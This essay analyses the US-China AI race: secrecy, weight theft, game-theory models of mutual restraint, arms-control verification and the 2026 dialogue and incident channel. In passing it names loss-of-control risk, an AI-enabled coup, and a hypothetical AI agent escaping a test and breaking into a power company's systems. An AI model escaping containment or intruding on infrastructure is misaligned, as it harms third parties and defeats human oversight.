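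Secrecy is more dangerous with AGI than it was with the atomic bomb, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't, while nobody can be sure how far a given model is from AGI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from this ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Letting China see that an American system was far from superintelligence would remove a reason to attack it, but if the system were close, openness would give China a reason to attack.

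Some strategists who want the United States to stay ahead also want more visibility. Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks proposed an alternative to a Manhattan Project that Fortune (2025) summarized as deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. Their form of deterrence needs transparency because a state can't threaten to sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the research organization RAND that calls for visibility into computing power at home and abroad, and for technology to verify possible agreements. Washington probably couldn't expect to inspect Chinese data centers if it kept the work in its own secret.

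### The case for tighter security

The risk of theft is a strong argument for secrecy. Training an advanced model is very expensive, but a thief can copy the weights for almost nothing. *Situational Awareness* had already argued that American companies guard their work too poorly, and Harris and Harris spent a year investigating the problem and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded that all the leading American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had access to them. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher said colleagues joked that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying.

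Harris and Harris fear that when a company gets close to superintelligence, China will copy what it needs, quietly sabotage the original and finish the work at home. "Until we've secured the labs," they write, "there is no lead for us to lose." If China did this, racing faster would mostly help China.

Much of Harris and Harris's evidence comes from anonymous interviews, which makes it difficult to judge how often such thefts have succeeded. But they also cite public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Harris and Harris that the company had little incentive to prevent theft, since weak security would bring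 at most a minor penalty while strong security might make it lose the race. If that is right, the government has good reason to impose security standards whether or not it runs its own project.

None of this requires a secret program. A company or a government can lock up its weights and still publish its budget, its test results and the names of the people in charge. Chessen and Martell think trying to lock up AGI knowledge will probably fail because the underlying techniques have spread around the world since 2017, but they too want to protect expensive models from theft and manipulation. These views are consistent because a model's weights are much easier to guard than techniques that thousands of researchers already understand.

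An unpublished training method, or a detailed record of how a company's monitoring failed, is a harder case because it might help a rival but also help outsiders judge whether a model is safe. Giving evaluators security clearances can reduce this conflict, though each person with access could leak the information. Of the three objections to secrecy, security concerns weaken the one about public control least, because voters don't need the model's weights to decide whether the program should exist or who should command it.

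Beyond securing the project, Harris and Harris would build it into an offensive counterintelligence effort that disrupts similar projects in rival countries. That would give China good reason to fear it even if its entire budget were public. They also want it to develop an AI-powered "denial capability" for use against adversaries. They call for democratic accountability, but they have blacked out part of the description of that capability in the public version of their study, so voters can't tell what they would be agreeing to.

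## What cooperation a race would give up

An American project built to disrupt Chinese AI, like the one Harris and Harris propose, would make it awkward to ask Chinese officials for help with safety. Critics of the race count such lost chances to cooperate among its drawbacks. The size of the loss depends on what the two countries could do together and whether rivalry prevents them from doing it.

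### What Quincy researchers have proposed

Jake Werner, who directs the Quincy Institute's East Asia program, made the general case for cooperation during a visit to Beijing in March 2025. He said it was very important for the two leading countries to "work together to address some of the potential problems" with AI (Dang 2025, *Quincy researcher*). The interview appeared in China Daily, a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in quoting Americans who want more cooperation with China. Werner may still be right, but the interview could well emphasize the parts of his view that Beijing likes.

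In a later Quincy paper on science more broadly, *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, Simon and Wagner (2025) describe a turn from scientific globalism to scientific nationalism in both countries. They discuss a model of "smart openness" and the science and technology agreement that the two governments renewed in 2024. The agreement is of limited use for AI because it now covers basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies.

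In *Why the US and China Should Work Together on AI*, written as an intern at the Quincy Institute, Spadaccini wanted the governments to help their best researchers share knowledge, which could build trust and make international regulation easier to agree on. Goldstein and Salib (2025), who were not writing for Quincy, went much further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposing that both countries back a single laboratory that would be the best in the world. If it worked, neither country would have to fear the other winning the race, but the plan would require each to give its main rival the technology it most wants to protect.

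Talking about accidents reveals far less than running a laboratory together, so an objection to the joint laboratory may not apply to Werner's suggestion.

### Why rivals might hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that even two governments that care only about their own survival should prefer not to race to superintelligence. They start from two assumptions that supporters of a race make. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, put survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.

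Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions. The first is war, since a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this if China didn't grasp the importance of superintelligence, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. But if China didn't grasp its importance, the United States would have no one to race. They think secrecy would fail. And China would expect to win only if it were so close behind that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

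The second danger is loss of control. Rivals can keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very suddenly. Methods that controlled the weaker system might then fail on the stronger one, with little time to invent replacements. The third danger is a coup in the United States, which would be much easier because a system that could overpower China's armed forces would also give the few people in charge of it an enormous advantage over other Americans.

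The argument doesn't apply to someone who expects gradual progress and only wants the United States to keep a general lead in technology, but that person has little reason to want a crash program.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating, but each will cooperate only if it expects the other to. The table gives an example with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

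| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by holding back too and only 3 by racing, because even the winner of a race faces the three dangers. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So there are two stable outcomes, in which both countries hold back or both race, because neither country would gain by changing course on its own.

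If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. The two games differ only in how much a government values winning. Leaders who think they can control superintelligence, and who aren't worried about war or a coup, will see a prisoner's dilemma where Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each country, but governments act on their own estimates of the dangers.

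### How sure each side would have to be

Let *q* be the probability Washington assigns to China holding back. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*q*, so holding back is better when *q* is above one half.

Katzke and Futerman infer too quickly that verification, meaning ways to check whether a country is keeping an agreement, could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. The required confidence also depends on what happens to a country that holds back while its rival races. Under their own assumptions, that country ends up at its rival's mercy. If this outcome is worth −10 to the United States rather than 0, Washington has to be about 92 percent sure that China will hold back too before holding back makes sense.

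Verification can lower that figure considerably. Suppose each country has a 90 percent chance of catching a secret project early enough to start its own, which would lead to an ordinary race worth 1 to each side. A country that holds back while the other cheats can then expect −0.1 instead of −10, and the cheater can expect 1.2 instead of 3. Washington would need to be only about 28 percent sure that the other side will hold back. Verification would also help in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would reduce a cheater's expected payoff from 5 to 1.4, below the 4 from mutual restraint.

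Early discovery matters a great deal in this example. If AI improves as suddenly as a decisive advantage requires, a country that discovers a secret project may have only weeks to respond.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. The problem is worst for a technology whose civilian and military uses look alike and are mixed throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is such a technology, and expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers and nobody would yet depend on its product.

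Katzke and Futerman's optimism about a superintelligence treaty is hard to share fully. The most advanced AI companies train their models for paying customers, and they could use the same chips and staff to develop superintelligence. Inspectors couldn't use satellites to distinguish the two kinds of work, so they would have to look inside the data centers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would also become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

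### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defense think tank, start from the fact that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which they say is why the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in it. This also gives states a strong motive to cheat on an arms control treaty, since the more a technology adds to a country's power, the more that country gains by developing it while others hold back. If only one side cheats, the treaty leaves the honest side worse off than it would be with no treaty.

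The history of biological weapons supports this worry. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them and then ran a huge secret program to make them. The convention had no inspections, so the case is stronger evidence against trusting unverified promises than against arms control in general. But AI may be no easier to inspect than biology, where vaccine and weapons laboratories can use much of the same equipment.

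Sharing technology carries a risk even when nobody breaks a treaty. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) cites China's 2006 agreement with the United States to build the AP1000, a nuclear reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. In 2014 US prosecutors charged a Chinese military officer with stealing AP1000 design specifications while Westinghouse was building the reactors in China. This is a good reason to be wary of a joint AI laboratory, but it has much less bearing on a telephone line for reporting accidents.

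### Safety measures without trust

Short of a treaty, the United States and China could take measures that would serve each country's own interests even if it expected the worst of the other. The United States "does not need to trust China", share its most advanced models or slow down to have a security interest in such measures, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, likewise accept that neither country is ready to slow down, but think the two have plenty to discuss. Even Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary when the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in 2022, wants to work with China on the risks of AI while outcompeting it on the technology (*Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on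 AI*, 2026).

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites a Cold War precedent: American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Locks on Soviet bombs made Americans safer too, because they reduced the chance that a rogue officer would start a war without making the bombs more powerful.

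AI safety methods can't always be separated from methods that make a model more useful. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product and a better military tool. Methods for protecting a model's weights from theft, or for testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, are closer to pure safety measures.

Some measures don't require an exchange of technology. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* calls their statement brief and non-binding. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides had negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not adherence to the policy, which each favored for its own reasons. Brookings suggests such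 parallel declarations as a model. They need no inspectors because each side agrees only to what it is already willing to do, but for the same reason they can't restrain a government that badly wants to build something.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks had started before Lima, in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, with a focus on military uses. Brookings, however, says the two sides sent mismatched delegations. Trump visited China two years later, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI.

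By September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments had just held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls their first AI dialogue, presumably not counting earlier talks in Geneva. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

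*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House's account of the results, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The two sides also agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI in general, so the dialogue's name is not evidence that they discussed limits on building superintelligence. China announced the incident channel too, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

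A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the U.S. government unless someone in Washington could quickly tell them what had happened. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

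The White House also set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account lists one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries, and mentions no agreed AI guardrails.

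American officials described a firmer result. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and had talked about superintelligence without discussing a specific definition.

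Bessent's version would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to every military use of AI. It is also vaguer, because a person can be "involved" in a decision by approving a list of targets that nobody has time to check. Xi's remarks about human control are compatible with what Bessent described, but they don't confirm it. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because Bessent described it on television but China's account omits it.

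On the day he met Xi, Trump still opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He seems willing to make limited arrangements directly with China as long as no international body can supervise American companies.

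### Lost chances or late ones

The 2026 meetings show that a country can race and cooperate at once, contrary to the simplest version of the argument. Trump was telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" at about the time his officials were setting up the dialogue. This is roughly what one would expect from the middle position. Yet none of the reported terms limits what either country may build or lets inspectors check, so the talks offer little evidence that the restraint Katzke and Futerman hope for is achievable.

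The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a useful comparison. The two governments set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It was worth having, but the arms race continued, and they did not agree to limit their long-range nuclear weapons until 1972.

Some critics think 2026 was a lost chance. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) warned that people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder" in which ceremony took the place of action. Prescott blamed Beijing and the AI industry as well as Washington, so American racing can't be the whole explanation. Delay may do harm whatever its cause. China Focus argues that time to set rules on AI is running out as commercial networks expand, and more than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the incident channel. It is hard to say how much of that delay came from race rhetoric,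 since the United States also changed presidents and fought a trade war with China in between.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says mistrust has grown even as both governments have taken the risks more seriously. Its example is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai. China too can use the language of cooperation to compete, and some people in Washington saw the organization as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip and AI supply chains.

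Washington's latest chip rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance. The meeting was still friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding, a brief hug, and unresolved disputes over chips and export controls. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test how far relations could improve.

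Chip controls probably do little harm to a channel for communicating about incidents, which both countries want regardless of which is ahead. They matter more for any agreement to limit AI development, which would tend to preserve the American lead. Chinese officials would have reason to refuse such an agreement while the United States was also tightening limits on their companies' access to chips. They might accept inspections in exchange for chips. Washington would then have to decide whether inspecting Chinese data centers was worth more than keeping them short of chips.
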